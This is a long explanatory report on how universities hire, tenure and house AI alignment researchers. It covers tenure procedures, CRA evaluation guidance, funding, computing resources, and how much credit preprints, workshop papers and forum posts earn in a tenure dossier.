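# Hiring, tenure and departmental homes for AI alignment faculty

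## How do universities hire and tenure faculty, and why is alignment research an awkward fit?

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. It is one part of AI safety, which covers all serious harms from AI. Universities also use a wider label, responsible AI, for work on fairness, privacy, ethics and applications, and that label may or may not include alignment. The field developed largely outside universities, in nonprofits and companies, and much of its research appears as preprints (papers released before or without peer review), workshop papers and posts on web forums. A university that wants an alignment researcher on its permanent staff must still use the same hiring procedure as it would for a chemist or a historian.

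In the United States and Canada the procedure leads to tenure, a permanent appointment that a university usually decides on about six years after hiring. Tenured professors lose their jobs only in extreme circumstances, such as a crime or the closure of their department, according to *When tenure fails* (Physics Today, 2023), which draws on conversations with a few dozen academics. Tenure is meant to let scholars pursue ideas whether or not they are popular, but assistant professors do not have it yet and are commonly advised to keep their research mainstream. Universities write their tenure rules for all fields, so any account of how alignment research fares under them is partly inference.

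### From an approved post to a tenure vote

A tenure-track post, meaning a fixed-term faculty post that leads to a tenure decision, begins with a faculty line, a budgeted permanent post that the department can refill when its holder leaves. Under *Communication #3* (2025), the appointment rules of the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, a large public research university, departments submit yearly hiring plans to the provost, the chief academic officer, and need approval before they start recruiting. They also need approval to refill an old post, so a department does not fully control even an established line.

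A department also has to justify the new position. At the University of Illinois Chicago (UIC), the College of Liberal Arts and Sciences asks departments where the new person would fit in their long-range plans, whether student demand warrants the post, what ties to other departments and outside funding might follow, and whether the department can offer savings towards the cost. UIC's *The Search*, a handbook page for heads of department, adds that all of this depends on state funding. So someone in the department must want an alignment researcher, or at least a post broad enough to include one, well before any candidate applies.

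Once the college agrees, the department forms a search committee and advertises the position. The UIC college asks for a committee with an odd number of members, at least one of them from another department, and for at least two faculty members to read every application. The committee usually invites three finalists to campus. Each gives a job talk (a research lecture open to the whole university) and meets faculty, students and an associate dean. If no exceptional candidate is found within the academic year, the dean may declare the search failed, and the department may have to ask the college again for approval.

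The successful finalist normally joins as an assistant professor and receives start-up money to set up a research programme. Physics Today puts this at several hundred thousand dollars for a theoretical physicist at an American research university and between $1 million and $2 million for an experimentalist. At Urbana-Champaign, the board of trustees approves every new tenure-system appointment. The provost must also agree before the department makes an offer that includes immediate tenure, a named chair or recurring campus money.

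Tenure-track faculty have a mid-term review about halfway through the probationary period. At Urbana-Champaign it falls in the third year, and the university's *Communication #13* (2025) tells departments to describe shortcomings in writing, as candidly as possible, so that the candidate has time to address them. Outside letters are optional at this stage. Departments must not promise tenure or estimate its likelihood, and a good review does not bind the people who vote three years later.

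At the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, the department starts to assemble the tenure dossier near the end of the fifth year or early in the sixth, according to the university's *Promotion and Tenure FAQs (AY2025-26)*. Everyone who judges the case uses this file, which contains the CV, publication list, statements, selected work, teaching record and letters. Under *Communication #9* (2025), the university's tenure procedure, the department writes its own evaluation of the research, usually concentrating on at least two publications. The candidate marks with an asterisk each publication that has passed "stringent editorial review by peers". The form has headings for books, journal articles, refereed conference papers, patents and several other categories, including "Other". It has no heading for preprints or forum posts, so they would presumably go under "Other", without the asterisk.

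Under the same rules, however, evaluators should be flexible enough to recognise emerging forms of excellence. There is also a special route for publicly engaged research, in which products such as policy reports and websites can count alongside conventional ones, and two of the external letters come from experts outside academia. An alignment researcher who advises a government might use this route. It seems a poor fit for one whose forum posts address fellow specialists, because the university defines public engagement as collaboration with outside communities or organisations. It also expects these candidates to have peer-reviewed articles, books or grants.

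At the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, a tenure file must include at least five external letters, which are confidential assessments by experts outside the university. The department, rather than the candidate, must nominate most of the letter writers, and those who are academics should normally be full professors. The campus committee discounts letters from the candidate's former professors, mentors and close collaborators, but a co-author on a paper with more than five authors may write if the department can defend the choice. Specialists outside academia may also write, which helps alignment research because so many of its experts work at companies. However, the university rejects an argument that an alignment researcher might well want to make, that only a very small community can judge the work and the candidate has ties to all of it. It reasons that scholarship worth tenure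 must have affected a much larger community.

The tenured members of the department then vote, and the head decides whether to send the case on. The school (where there is one), the college and the campus each review it in turn, with a committee advising an administrator, until the provost makes the final recommendation and the trustees grant tenure. A case needs approval at every level. A candidate who is turned down can ask the same level to reconsider, but the next level up will review only whether the procedure was correct. On paper, this gives the home department something close to a veto, even if a dean or research centre supports the candidate. Details vary at other universities. The University at Albany's *Overview of the Tenure & Promotion Review Process* describes two or three levels, each with a faculty vote and an administrator's recommendation, followed by a decision by the president.

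Most people on the later committees come from other fields. Urbana-Champaign's *AY2025-26 Campus Committee on Promotion and Tenure* lists twelve faculty members: four from liberal arts and sciences, two from engineering, and one each from media, agriculture, fine and applied arts, applied health sciences, veterinary medicine and the library. They normally review cases in six or seven meetings. Anyone who took part in the department's review must stay out of the later ones, so the candidate's closest colleagues are the most likely to be excluded as the file moves up. Texas Tech University's *Frequently Asked Question About Tenure and Promotion Procedures* describes a similar bar on voting twice.

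These committees generally judge how well the department has made its case, not the research itself. This can help alignment candidates, because a veterinary scientist on the committee does not have to be persuaded that an argument about deceptive AI systems is sound, as long as the department and the letter writers are persuaded. It can also hurt them, because a committee member who cannot judge the work has to rely on the asterisks, the names of the venues and the standing of the letter writers.

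Outright tenure denials are uncommon. Physics Today reports that Columbia University grants tenure in 96% of cases, by one professor's account, and that the rate in the University of Arizona's College of Science exceeded 90% between 2008 and 2019. Those figures exclude faculty who left before the vote. A 2012 study by Deborah Kaminski and Cheryl Geisler, which the article cites, followed 2,966 assistant professors in science and engineering at 14 American universities. Only about 64% were promoted to associate professor, which usually brings tenure, at the university where they started. Pennsylvania State University's physics department denied no one tenure in ten years, but two assistant professors left after gentle urging. Much of the selection therefore happens before the formal decision, where outsiders can't see it.

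### Permanent posts without tenure: the United Kingdom

British universities do not offer tenure in the American sense. The *Education Reform Act 1988* created commissioners with the power to rewrite universities' statutes to let them dismiss academics for redundancy. The change applied to academics appointed or promoted on or after 20 November 1987. Under the Act, an academic is redundant if the university has stopped or intends to stop the activity it employed them for, or needs fewer people to do it. The commissioners also had to consider academics' freedom to put forward controversial or unpopular opinions without risking their jobs. Most of the older, chartered universities then adopted a model employment statute, according to *University statutes* (2007), a page by the University and College Union.

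British academics instead have open-ended contracts, which have no end date. In a later complaint against the UK government, UCU argued that tenure had gone, that fixed-term work had become routine and that academic staff had no real job security. Fixed-term work is far more common among research-only staff than among those who also teach. Sahin (2026), in *UK academia risks becoming a two-tier workforce*, analysed national staffing data for 2024–25 and found that 64% of research-only staff were on fixed terms, while 94% of academics who both teach and do research had open-ended contracts.

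An open-ended contract still lasts only as long as the university wants to continue the activity. Times Higher Education's *Number of academics working in the UK falls for first time* (2026) reported that the number of UK academics fell in 2024–25 for the first time in a ten-year record, from 246,930 to 244,755, as some universities cut more than a fifth of their staff. A small specialism is more exposed under this arrangement than under American tenure, because a decision to stop doing alignment research could itself be grounds for redundancy.

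### Posts on soft money

Many university researchers on both sides of the Atlantic have neither kind of permanent contract. Their salaries come from soft money, meaning time-limited grants or gifts rather than the university's permanent budget. Sahin attributes the high share of fixed-term contracts among British research staff to this kind of funding.

Research professorships and postdoctoral posts are much easier to create than a faculty line. The University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign generally lets a unit appoint a research professor without the provost's approval if outside money covers the whole cost. Postdoctoral researchers, recent PhDs in temporary training posts, are appointed for up to a year at a time and normally five years in all. Neither post leads to a tenure decision, although a research professor can have a title, a laboratory and a long career. Maureen Feineman, a geochemist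 who left the tenure track at Penn State and stayed on as a research professor, told Physics Today that her pay was comparable to a tenured colleague's and that she was much happier, but that she had no job security. Adina Paytan runs a large group at the University of California, Santa Cruz, on grants alone. This route will appeal to a donor who wants alignment research to start soon, because no department has to give up a line.

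### Alignment in and out of universities

Modern alignment research began outside academia. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, traces it to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) around 2000. Established academics joined over the following years. In a 2003 paper, Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher who later led the university's Future of Humanity Institute, popularised the "paperclip maximizer", an imagined AI that sacrifices everything else to its single goal of making paperclips. In 2016 the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at the University of California, Berkeley.

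From the early 2010s, DeepMind and similar companies drew researchers away from universities by offering people who cared about alignment more resources, research time and prestige than a university could. Around 2022, as competition intensified, DeepMind and OpenAI began to restrict what their staff could publish. Nonprofits such as Redwood Research and Apollo Research offered another alternative to academia, with some of a university's freedom and a faster pace.

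Until quite recently, most academics wrote alignment research off as "very fringe", David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models and was then at Harvard and about to become a professor at Boston University, compared their wariness to the suspicion people feel towards someone recruiting for a religion. She says safety research has since become a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments, with no shortage of students. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to alignment with mentors, rose roughly twentyfold in three years.

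These are the impressions of two people close to the subject, and a surge of applicants to a training programme doesn't measure the number of faculty posts. Student demand helps a department argue for a faculty position, as the UIC questions show. But attitudes may change more slowly on tenure committees than among students, because the people who vote are tenured and many will have formed their view of alignment while it was still fringe.

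### Three mismatches

The most visible difficulty is where the work appears. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, complained to Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he likened to three years elsewhere. Many alignment researchers publish first, or only, on LessWrong, a community forum, or on its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. In 2023 Krueger listed the reasons that researchers outside academia gave him for avoiding machine-learning venues: they already work with everyone they want to talk to, they do not know how to write such papers, and they are busy with other things. None of these reasons helps a candidate at a tenure review. Machine-learning researchers of every kind also publish informally by posting preprints, and a preprint that later appears at a refereed conference counts like any other refereed paper. Work that is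 never submitted for review is a harder case, because how much credit a committee gives it depends on the discipline and, in computing, on professional guidance about which publications count.

Alignment research does not belong to a single discipline. Bostrom's paper was philosophy, Russell's centre grew out of computer science, and MIRI belonged to no department. But a tenure case has to start with a vote in a particular department (or two, for a shared post), whose members compare the candidate with others in their own field. They may also dislike how newcomers work. Some researchers in natural language processing, the part of AI concerned with human language, complain that newcomers who study the inner workings of models ignore mainstream venues and rediscover existing methods. A letter from someone with that opinion could seriously damage a candidate's tenure case.

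A department that hires someone to start work in a new subfield may have doubts about the subfield by the time that person comes up for tenure. In 2004 Iowa State University refused tenure to David Meltzer, whom its physics department had hired to set up research on physics education. He told Physics Today that the department had had second thoughts about the subfield, though he also mentioned a personal element. This is his own account of one case in another science, but the same risk would apply to any department that hires its first alignment professor while the topic is fashionable.

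Alignment research is also an awkward fit because of how it is funded. US federal agencies have shown limited interest in funding it, so the field relies on donors, many of them tied to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to do the most good per dollar. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI, including universities, according to Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving. Grants normally help a tenure case, but it is much less clear whether a committee gives a gift from such a donor the same weight as a competitive federal award. The field is also close-knit, which could shrink the pool of letter writers, since the Illinois rules treat a shared grant or a close collaboration as a conflict of interest.

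Outside money is also risky when it pays the salary of someone on the tenure track. The department gets six years of teaching without paying for it, then has to cover the salary itself if it grants tenure, which gives it an incentive not to. Derrick Lampkin, a glaciologist whom the University of Maryland denied tenure in 2019, suspects that this happened to him, but he cannot prove it because tenure deliberations are confidential.

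Stability here means that alignment research and teaching at a university continue after a particular person, donor or grant is gone. Tenure does not guarantee this, because it protects the professor, who is free to change subjects or leave for a company. When the professor leaves, the position goes back into the department's hiring plan, where alignment has to compete with every other subject the department would like to add.

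## What does a computer science department count towards tenure, and what does it offer?

Computer science is the most likely home for an alignment researcher who trains or tests AI models or studies how they work internally. It is also one of the few disciplines with a professional body that has advised universities for more than 25 years on how to judge researchers in the field. That body, the Computing Research Association (CRA), represents nearly 300 North American departments, laboratories, centres and companies that do computing research. Its advice began with *Evaluating Computer Scientists and Engineers For Promotion and Tenure*, a 1999 memo by David Patterson, Lawrence Snyder and Jeffrey Ullman. The advice is not binding. It covers computing as a whole and never mentions alignment, so its implications for alignment researchers have to be inferred.

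### From counting journals to reading a few papers

In 1999, universities generally judged computer scientists by their articles in archival journals, and some simply checked whether the number of articles passed a threshold. Patterson, Snyder and Ullman replied that experimental computer scientists had good reasons to prefer conferences. A conference paper appeared in about seven months, compared with one to two years for a journal article, and received four or five reviews instead of two or three. The best conferences were also generally more selective than the best journals. The three researchers conceded only that conference papers are short and leave little time for polishing.

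They also defended artefacts, meaning the software, chips, robots and other things that researchers build. They wanted letter writers to know the candidate's artefacts as well as the publications, because people can run an artefact and learn things about it that don't fit in a paper. They borrowed a test from the computer scientist Fred Brooks, which says that anyone can create something new, so the researcher has to show that the creation is better than what existed before.

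Much alignment research could pass this test, such as work on a training method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably. The test is harder to apply to an argument about how future AI systems might deceive their developers, because nobody has a system on which to measure the improvement. Such an argument might still qualify, since the 1999 memo's definition of impact includes work that changes the questions other researchers ask or shows that a goal is impossible.

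By 2015 the Computing Research Association (CRA) was more worried about the number of publications. *Incentivizing Quality and Impact* (Friedman and Schneider, 2015) drew on interviews with more than 75 heads of academic and industrial computing units. It recommended that hiring committees judge candidates on their best one or two publications, alongside the research statement and other usual material. For tenure, it recommended judging candidates on their three to five most important publications, which could include software systems and other artefacts. Outside reviewers would comment on the impact, depth and scholarship of those items. At reviews before tenure, a department could accept earlier signs of progress, such as a working prototype or a talk on unfinished work.

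This helps a candidate with a few strong papers, but not one whose research exists only on a forum. Friedman and Schneider also foresaw that people might take fewer risks and avoid projects that they do not lead. The second effect could hurt an alignment professor who contributes one experiment to a large collaboration with a company, because that paper may not look like one of the professor's own best five.

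In 2025 the CRA published two more documents, both by the same eleven people, ten at universities and one at Microsoft. The shorter one, *Unique Considerations for Evaluating Computing Researchers* (Amato, Daescu and colleagues, 2025), is for deans, provosts and presidents. It calls rigorously peer-reviewed conferences the primary place to publish computing research, and describes them as equal or preferable to journals and generally very competitive, with acceptance rates under 20% as an example. It also lists other ways to share research: books, open-source software, datasets, benchmarks (standard tests for comparing systems), patents, "early dissemination" and interdisciplinary products such as legal briefs.

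The document doesn't define "early dissemination", though the term presumably includes preprints. Benchmarks and datasets are probably more useful to an alignment candidate, because a set of safety tests that other laboratories adopt clearly fits the list. The document also recommends that tenure files describe the standards of the candidate's subdiscipline, since PhD students in some areas publish two or three papers in total, while those in others publish several a year. A department could use that advice to explain alignment's publishing habits to campus committee members from other fields.

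The longer document, *Hiring and Promotion Guidance for Computing Researchers* (Amato, Daescu and colleagues, September 2025), is for committees and heads of department. It treats the quality of a conference or journal as useful but not conclusive evidence, because strong venues publish some insignificant papers and weaker ones publish some good papers. It recognises four kinds of scholarly contribution, any of which an alignment researcher could make: engineering, empirical, methodological and theoretical.

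They are more cautious about artefacts. Reviewers may look at downloads, numbers of users, patents and licences, but experts should judge the quality, including the intellectual merit of the work behind the artefact. They repeat a point from 1999 that a valuable and much-downloaded program may contain no significant intellectual contribution. So if an alignment researcher writes a popular tool for inspecting the inside of AI models, the letters need to explain what was new about the idea. They also warn that unreviewed preprints can help make a dubious record look impressive.

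### Letters from companies and nonprofits

A committee that stops counting papers depends much more on its letter writers. Amato and colleagues recommend about three letters for hiring and four or five for promotion, because some universities now ask for so many that the burden on the field has become untenable. Urbana-Champaign's minimum of five is at the top of this range. They want departments to send the writers a few representative publications and artefacts, with any data needed to reproduce the results. They also encourage departments to describe the candidate's teaching load and resources, so that a letter writer at a company with thousands of processors does not expect the same output from a professor with four.

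They "strongly suggest" that universities accept at least some letters from researchers in industry and government laboratories. In 1999 the CRA had already called a ban on such letters a serious handicap for experimentalists. Because so many alignment experts work outside universities, a candidate's file might contain no well-informed letters unless the university follows this advice. The recommendation names only industry and government, but in the summary they ask for evaluators "from all sectors", which would include nonprofits.

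These experts often have ties to the candidate that could bias their letters. They may have written papers together, or the expert's company may have hired the candidate's students as interns or given money to the candidate's laboratory. In their July document, Amato and colleagues treat industry grants and gifts as validation of a professor's research as well as support for it, so one company could in principle vouch for the same candidate twice, with a gift and with a letter. A company scientist might also want to hire the candidate, or might resent research that exposed flaws in the company's models. Letters from nonprofits raise a similar problem if the same donor funds both the writer and the candidate, which is quite likely in a field with so few large donors.

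The 1999 memo recommended choosing letter writers from among collaborators, competitors, industrial colleagues and users, because they know the contribution best. It accepted that their letters could be biased, and left the committee to allow for this and perhaps seek further advice. At Urbana-Champaign, by contrast, the campus committee discounts letters from close collaborators. The 2025 guidance encourages industry letters but sets no rules on conflicts of interest, so a candidate has to follow the university's rules. The safest file would probably combine letters from company experts who have no ties to the candidate with letters from professors in neighbouring areas of machine learning.

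### What departments put in writing

The CRA's advice does reach some of the people who vote on tenure. According to the *CS Department Tenure Guidelines* at Swarthmore, a small liberal arts college, the computer science department sends the CRA's July 2025 document to the college's tenure committee with each dossier, mainly to explain conference papers. The department calls peer-reviewed conference or journal papers "an important component" of a candidate's research. It recognises that subfields differ in where and how often they publish and in what else they produce, and it asks experts in the candidate's own subfield for letters.

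Alignment researchers should find these criteria fairly welcoming, but they may also need to publish something more conventional. Swarthmore's department regards research on computing education highly and counts it towards tenure, but does not consider it sufficient on its own. A department could take the same view of alignment.

American University's *Computer Science TPR Guidelines Tenure Line March 2023* (2023) still repeat, almost word for word, the CRA's 1999 sentence about conference papers and artefacts as ways to transmit ideas. The department added its own examples, including games and computer-based artwork.

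Other departments are vaguer or attach conditions. Purdue University's *Computer Science Criteria* contain "no fixed criteria for evaluation or decision", though an assistant professor whose research shows no promise of national distinction is unlikely to be promoted. This leaves room for unusual work but gives candidates few firm standards to cite in their favor. Saint Louis University counts papers written with researchers from other disciplines, in any venue, but judges them by the quality and significance of their computer science. An alignment researcher there who wrote a paper with a philosopher would get credit for the computing part.

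These four departments are too few to generalize from, and two were included because they borrow from the CRA. Larger studies suggest that universities still rely heavily on conventional measures. In *How significant are the public dimensions of faculty work*, Alperin, Muñoz Nieves and colleagues (2019) searched 864 review, promotion and tenure documents from 129 universities in the United States and Canada for particular terms. The documents gave significant space to traditional research outputs and citation measures. They mentioned the public and the community mostly in connection with service, which counts for less than research or teaching. This matters to alignment researchers who advise governments, because Amato and colleagues also classify such advice as service. However, a search for terms can't show how committees weigh them, and the collection ended in 2017, well before the latest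 CRA guidance.

*Regional and institutional trends in assessment for academic promotion* (Lim, D'Ippoliti and colleagues, 2025) examined 532 policies from universities and government agencies in 121 countries. When weighted by the number of researchers in each country, 97% of policies assessed research outputs and 79% assessed funding. Quantitative measures of research were used in 92% and qualitative ones in 77%, and 61% used the number of publications, which the CRA tells departments not to rely on.

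These figures cover promotion to full professor in all disciplines, so they are only indirect evidence about tenure in computing. In the Global North, 89% of universities' own policies included some qualitative judgement, which is closer to the CRA's position. But a candidate can't expect a good course or public service to make up for thin research. *The evaluation of scholarship in academic promotion and tenure processes*, a 2018 review, found that most faculty in every discipline assume that nothing compensates for a weak publication record.

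Friedman and Schneider cautioned that winning grants does not necessarily show research quality. More than a decade later, Allen and Taufer wrote in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research* (2026) that, in their experience, universities often treat grants as a significant sign of excellence. They worry that this will lead assistant professors to study what is fundable instead of what they think is most important. Grants have also become harder to win. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) funded 19% of proposals in the 2025 fiscal year, down from 26%, and made about 20% fewer new grants. This decline probably makes alignment researchers even more dependent on donors and companies.

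### Students, colleagues and the job market

A computer science department gives alignment researchers access to doctoral students. The Computing Research Association's *Doctoral Programs*, part of its annual Taulbee Survey of computing departments, reports 16,989 computer science doctoral students across 128 units in 2025, an average of about 133 each. Specialties related to AI and machine learning accounted for the largest share of new doctorates. The median programme awarded about 0.45 doctorates a year per tenure-track professor, so a typical professor sees a student graduate roughly every two years.

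A new alignment professor could therefore train two or three PhDs before tenure, if the students start early enough. Many would then leave universities, since 61% of new American PhDs with known jobs went to industry in 2025. Applicants are plentiful. In the departments the CRA tracks from year to year, international applications rose by 88% between 2022 and 2025, to 29,071, and domestic ones rose by 44%. But new computer science doctoral enrolments in those departments fell by 15% in 2025, which suggests that enrolment is limited by the number of places and the money to pay for them.

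Teaching demand used to be an easy argument for new posts in computing, but it is now less reliable. The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* reports that new computer science enrolments fell by 12.9% at bachelor's level and 10.3% at master's level among departments with five years of data. A broader comparison in the survey, which includes other computing fields and covers a different set of departments, shows a 1.2% rise in new bachelor's students. Total master's enrolment fell by about a quarter in both comparisons, and many departments depend on income from master's students. A department that wants to hire in alignment may now have to show demand for AI courses in particular.

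The Computing Research Association's *Faculty Growth & Attrition* reports that the numbers of assistant, associate and full professors all fell in 2025, the first year since 2020 in which all three ranks shrank. The number of assistant professors fell by 6.6%, but departments planned to increase it by 11.5% over the following year. They filled 303 of the 388 assistant professor posts they tried to fill in 2025. Across all ranks, posts most often went unfilled because candidates turned down the offer, so a strong alignment candidate may have some room to negotiate.

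More of these candidates now have postdoctoral experience. Amato and colleagues report that 33% of new assistant professors in 2024 had done a postdoc, up from 15% in 2018, while 30% had come straight from a PhD, down from 38%. In the 2025 survey, 38% of new assistant professors were recent postdocs and 17% were new PhDs, and most of the others had moved from another university. A postdoc gives an alignment researcher time to turn informal work into refereed papers, but it also delays a permanent job while companies are recruiting. Moving back from a company is less common. Only 13% of new hires at all ranks came from industry, and the CRA says these moves are concentrated in posts off the tenure track.

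Amato and colleagues note that private universities usually offer more start-up money than public ones, and computer science departments more than information schools, but they give no amounts. For alignment researchers who run experiments, the share they can spend on computing may matter more than the total.

A computer science post also brings standing among machine-learning researchers, which is harder to measure. The professor works alongside people who review for the main conferences and can write credible tenure letters. University researchers are still a large presence at these conferences. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covers about 6,500 papers on foundation models, which are large AI models that people adapt to many tasks. The papers were submitted to eight leading conferences between 2022 and 2024, and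 nearly all were accepted. A university researcher was the senior author of 4,851 and a company researcher of 1,425, although Google and Microsoft each produced more papers than any single university.

### Computing power and access to models

Computing power is the main thing a company can offer that a department can't match. Allen and Taufer report that industry produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, and that the research group Epoch AI identified none from academia. They also cite a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs (the chips that train and run most AI models) at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. The survey is probably the one in *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), which was open to students and postdocs as well as professors. If so, the figures describe what members of research groups can use, which may differ from what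 a professor controls.

Hao and colleagues found that accepted papers used a median of four GPUs, and that most projects used between one and eight. The true number may be higher. Only about 17% of papers stated how many GPUs they used, and when the researchers compared 140 papers with their first authors' accounts, 46% of the authors had used more GPUs than the paper stated. Projects that trained a model from scratch needed significantly more, but these made up only 13% of projects. Nearly half studied models in use, and 36% adapted or analysed models after their initial training. Much alignment research, such as testing whether a model misleads its users, belongs in these last two groups.

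More computing power seems to go with more recognition. Hao and colleagues found a modest link between the number of GPUs and citations, and a stronger one for total processing power. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, a 2026 analysis of 13,921 papers from three leading conferences on language processing, also found positive links, but processing power explained little of the difference in citations between papers. Neither study can separate the effect of hardware from that of a famous university or a well-connected group. On this evidence, a shortage of GPUs limits the questions an alignment professor can study, but it need not prevent a strong tenure case.

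Resources also depend on the university. Median research spending at American PhD-granting computing departments rose by about half between 2020 and 2025, according to Allen and Taufer. In the latest year, though, spending at the 90th percentile rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million, while spending in the bottom quarter barely changed. Shared national facilities make up some of the difference. The pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US government programme, supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. In September 2026 the NSF awarded $35 million for an operations centre to turn it into a permanent service. It is too early to know how much computing time an individual professor will get.

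Access to the models themselves is a separate problem. Meta's Llama models appeared most often in Hao and colleagues' papers. They are open-weight, which means anyone can download their internal parameters, study them and retrain the models. Closed models such as OpenAI's GPT series came second. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), the report of an NSF workshop, describes academics paying to send questions to closed models, but this does not let them look inside. An alignment professor can therefore examine the workings of an open model but only test the behaviour of a closed one, and reviewers may well ask whether findings about the first carry over to the second. Both sources predate the current generation of models, and comparable figures for 2025 and 2026 are lacking.

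According to the NSF workshop report, some academics also get computing power by working with companies or sending students there as interns. This gives them access to clusters of hundreds to tens of thousands of GPUs, while a shared university cluster typically has a few hundred. But they can't always publish the results, and unpublished results count for little in a tenure file. If the university has strict conflict-of-interest rules, a joint project could also disqualify the company's researchers from writing tenure letters.

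## How far can preprints, workshop papers and forum posts carry a tenure case?

Public research that has never passed formal peer review is harder to classify in a tenure dossier than results a company keeps private. It might count as a publication, as evidence that the candidate has influenced other people, or as neither. The Illinois rules and the CRA's guidance do not assign every form of output to one of these categories, so the last column of the table is an inference from them for a computer science department in North America.

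| Form | Checking before release | Can others cite it? | Likely use in a dossier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint that a conference or journal later accepts | Basic screening, then peer review | Yes, preferably in the reviewed version | Publication |
| Preprint that never reaches a conference or journal | Basic screening only | Yes | Evidence of influence, if others have used it |
| Non-archival workshop paper | Light review | Yes, if the author also posts it somewhere permanent | Minor item, or evidence of influence |
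| Forum post | No formal review; readers comment afterwards | Yes, as a web page, though some academics may be reluctant | Evidence of influence if letter writers confirm it, otherwise background |
| Long article on a laboratory's website | Internal review, which may concern publicity more than rigour | Yes, as a web page | Evidence of influence, if the candidate's own part is clear |

### Preprints

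A preprint is easiest to count towards tenure when a conference or journal later accepts it, because the candidate can then list the version that passed peer review. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *How many preprints have actually been printed and why*, explain that servers such as arXiv, the main one for computer science, screen for plagiarism and unscientific content but cannot guarantee academic quality. The preprint is still useful before the formal version appears, because it can already collect citations.

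Amato and colleagues acknowledge that a preprint may have more citations and downloads than its eventual reviewed version. They ask authors and reviewers to link the two and publicize the final one. This advice doesn't help a committee faced with an influential preprint that never got a reviewed version. Their warning that unreviewed items can make up a "seemingly impressive record" is about the length of the publication list. A committee can accept both points if it considers who has used a preprint and ignores how many preprints there are.

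Most computer science preprints seem to reach a reviewed outlet. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Everyone Else Does It*, put the share at about 77%, citing Lin and colleagues. That team collected 141,961 computer science preprints first posted between 2008 and 2017, and in 2019 looked for published versions. arXiv's records had publication details for 28.7% of them. A search of two bibliographic databases for the same title and first author found another 37%. The team then trained a language model to recognise papers whose titles had changed, which added 11.4%.

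The last step is the least reliable, because the model classified only 78% of its test cases correctly. The total also includes papers that authors posted after publication, which raises the published share. On the other hand, the search missed outlets that the databases do not index. The published share fell over the decade, but the newest preprints had had less than two years to appear in print. *Evolving Methods for Evaluating and Disseminating Computing Research* (Zorn, Conte and colleagues, 2020) reports that the number of AI papers on arXiv grew from roughly 500 in 2010 to 13,000 in 2017. The sample behind the 77% figure ends before the boom that followed ChatGPT. The figure is at best a loose guide to alignment preprints in 2026. A tenure committee has little use for the figure anyway, because members can see which of the candidate's preprints were accepted.

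Preprints that stay unpublished usually attract little attention. Lin and colleagues found that they had a median of one citation and 37% had never been cited, compared with a median of ten and 11% for published ones. Good papers are probably more likely both to be accepted and to be cited, so peer review may not be the cause. Some unpublished preprints are also exceptions. "ADADELTA", a 2012 preprint about a method for training neural networks, had more than 3,000 citations without being published. A candidate could reasonably put a preprint like that among the three to five items that the CRA wants committees to read, but someone with ten uncited preprints would do better to leave most of them out of the discussion.

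Researchers disagree about how much credit preprints deserve. In a November 2025 study, Zhou and colleagues interviewed 15 people in AI and human-computer interaction, including seven PhD students and five professors. Thirteen gave visibility as an important reason to post preprints, and nine described preprinting as the norm in their community. Eleven complained that peer review was poor or too strict. One assistant professor, who had waited almost two years for an accepted article to appear online, considered preprints essential for people without tenure. Another, who was about to start his post, said that someone on the tenure track wants to get papers out somewhere and start collecting citations.

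Five participants named the lack of formal recognition, including in tenure decisions, as a significant drawback, and ten worried about quality control. Only two, a full professor and an associate professor, were senior enough that they probably vote on tenure cases, and both were wary. The full professor, with more than 30 years' experience, said "there's a lot of garbage on arXiv", though she did not think published papers were automatically better. The associate professor said a preprint was "not the same as getting an actual publication", even though one of hers had helped her recruit a PhD student.

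Two people can't represent tenure committees in general. Zhou and colleagues point out that their sample is small, leans towards PhD students and reflects people with strong opinions. The study is good evidence of why researchers post preprints, but much weaker evidence of how universities treat them, because it didn't include tenure files.

### Workshop papers, forum posts and company articles

Non-archival workshops review papers lightly and do not publish them in formal proceedings, so an author can usually submit a fuller version to a conference later. This makes a workshop a sensible place for an early result. Some workshop papers also find a large audience. A PhD student told Zhou and colleagues that her most cited paper was a workshop paper, ahead of her papers in prestigious conferences and journals. She had posted it on arXiv because the workshop had no proceedings and she hoped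 to find collaborators.

If she were up for tenure, her least reviewed paper would be the one with the most evidence of influence. It would probably not earn an asterisk under the Illinois rules, but she could still describe in her research statement how others had used it, and the letter writers could confirm her account.

Readers scrutinize forum posts after publication. Transformer describes the discussions on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum as detailed, quick and in good faith to a degree rare in traditional venues. The comments are public, so a committee member could read the objections and replies, which few journals allow. But nobody has to comment, so a lack of objections may only mean that no one read the post carefully.

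To join the Alignment Forum, people need "significant trust" from existing members, which they can earn by posting good alignment work on LessWrong. A job in alignment is not enough. This admission process screens authors rather than individual posts, and existing members make the judgement, so an engineering professor on a campus committee has no particular reason to trust it.

The forums may also put off some of the academics whose letters a candidate needs. LessWrong hosts posts on transhumanism alongside technical research. Krueger, the Montreal professor, wrote there that unsupported claims on the site lead some established researchers to dismiss its users as ignorant and overconfident. A post therefore helps a dossier most when someone can point to a specific consequence, such as an experiment another group ran because of it. Otherwise it probably belongs in the research statement,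 as background to the reviewed papers.

More people may have reviewed a long article on a laboratory's website than a forum post, but not necessarily to check the science. A former OpenAI employee described the company's review process to Transformer as an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff. Most comments from outside the research team were about how the work would look. A former researcher there said that claims about how good AI will be faced a much lower bar than claims about its downsides. These sources are unnamed and describe one company, and other laboratories may be stricter about the science. Even so, a tenure committee would be unwise to treat a company's approval as a substitute for peer review.

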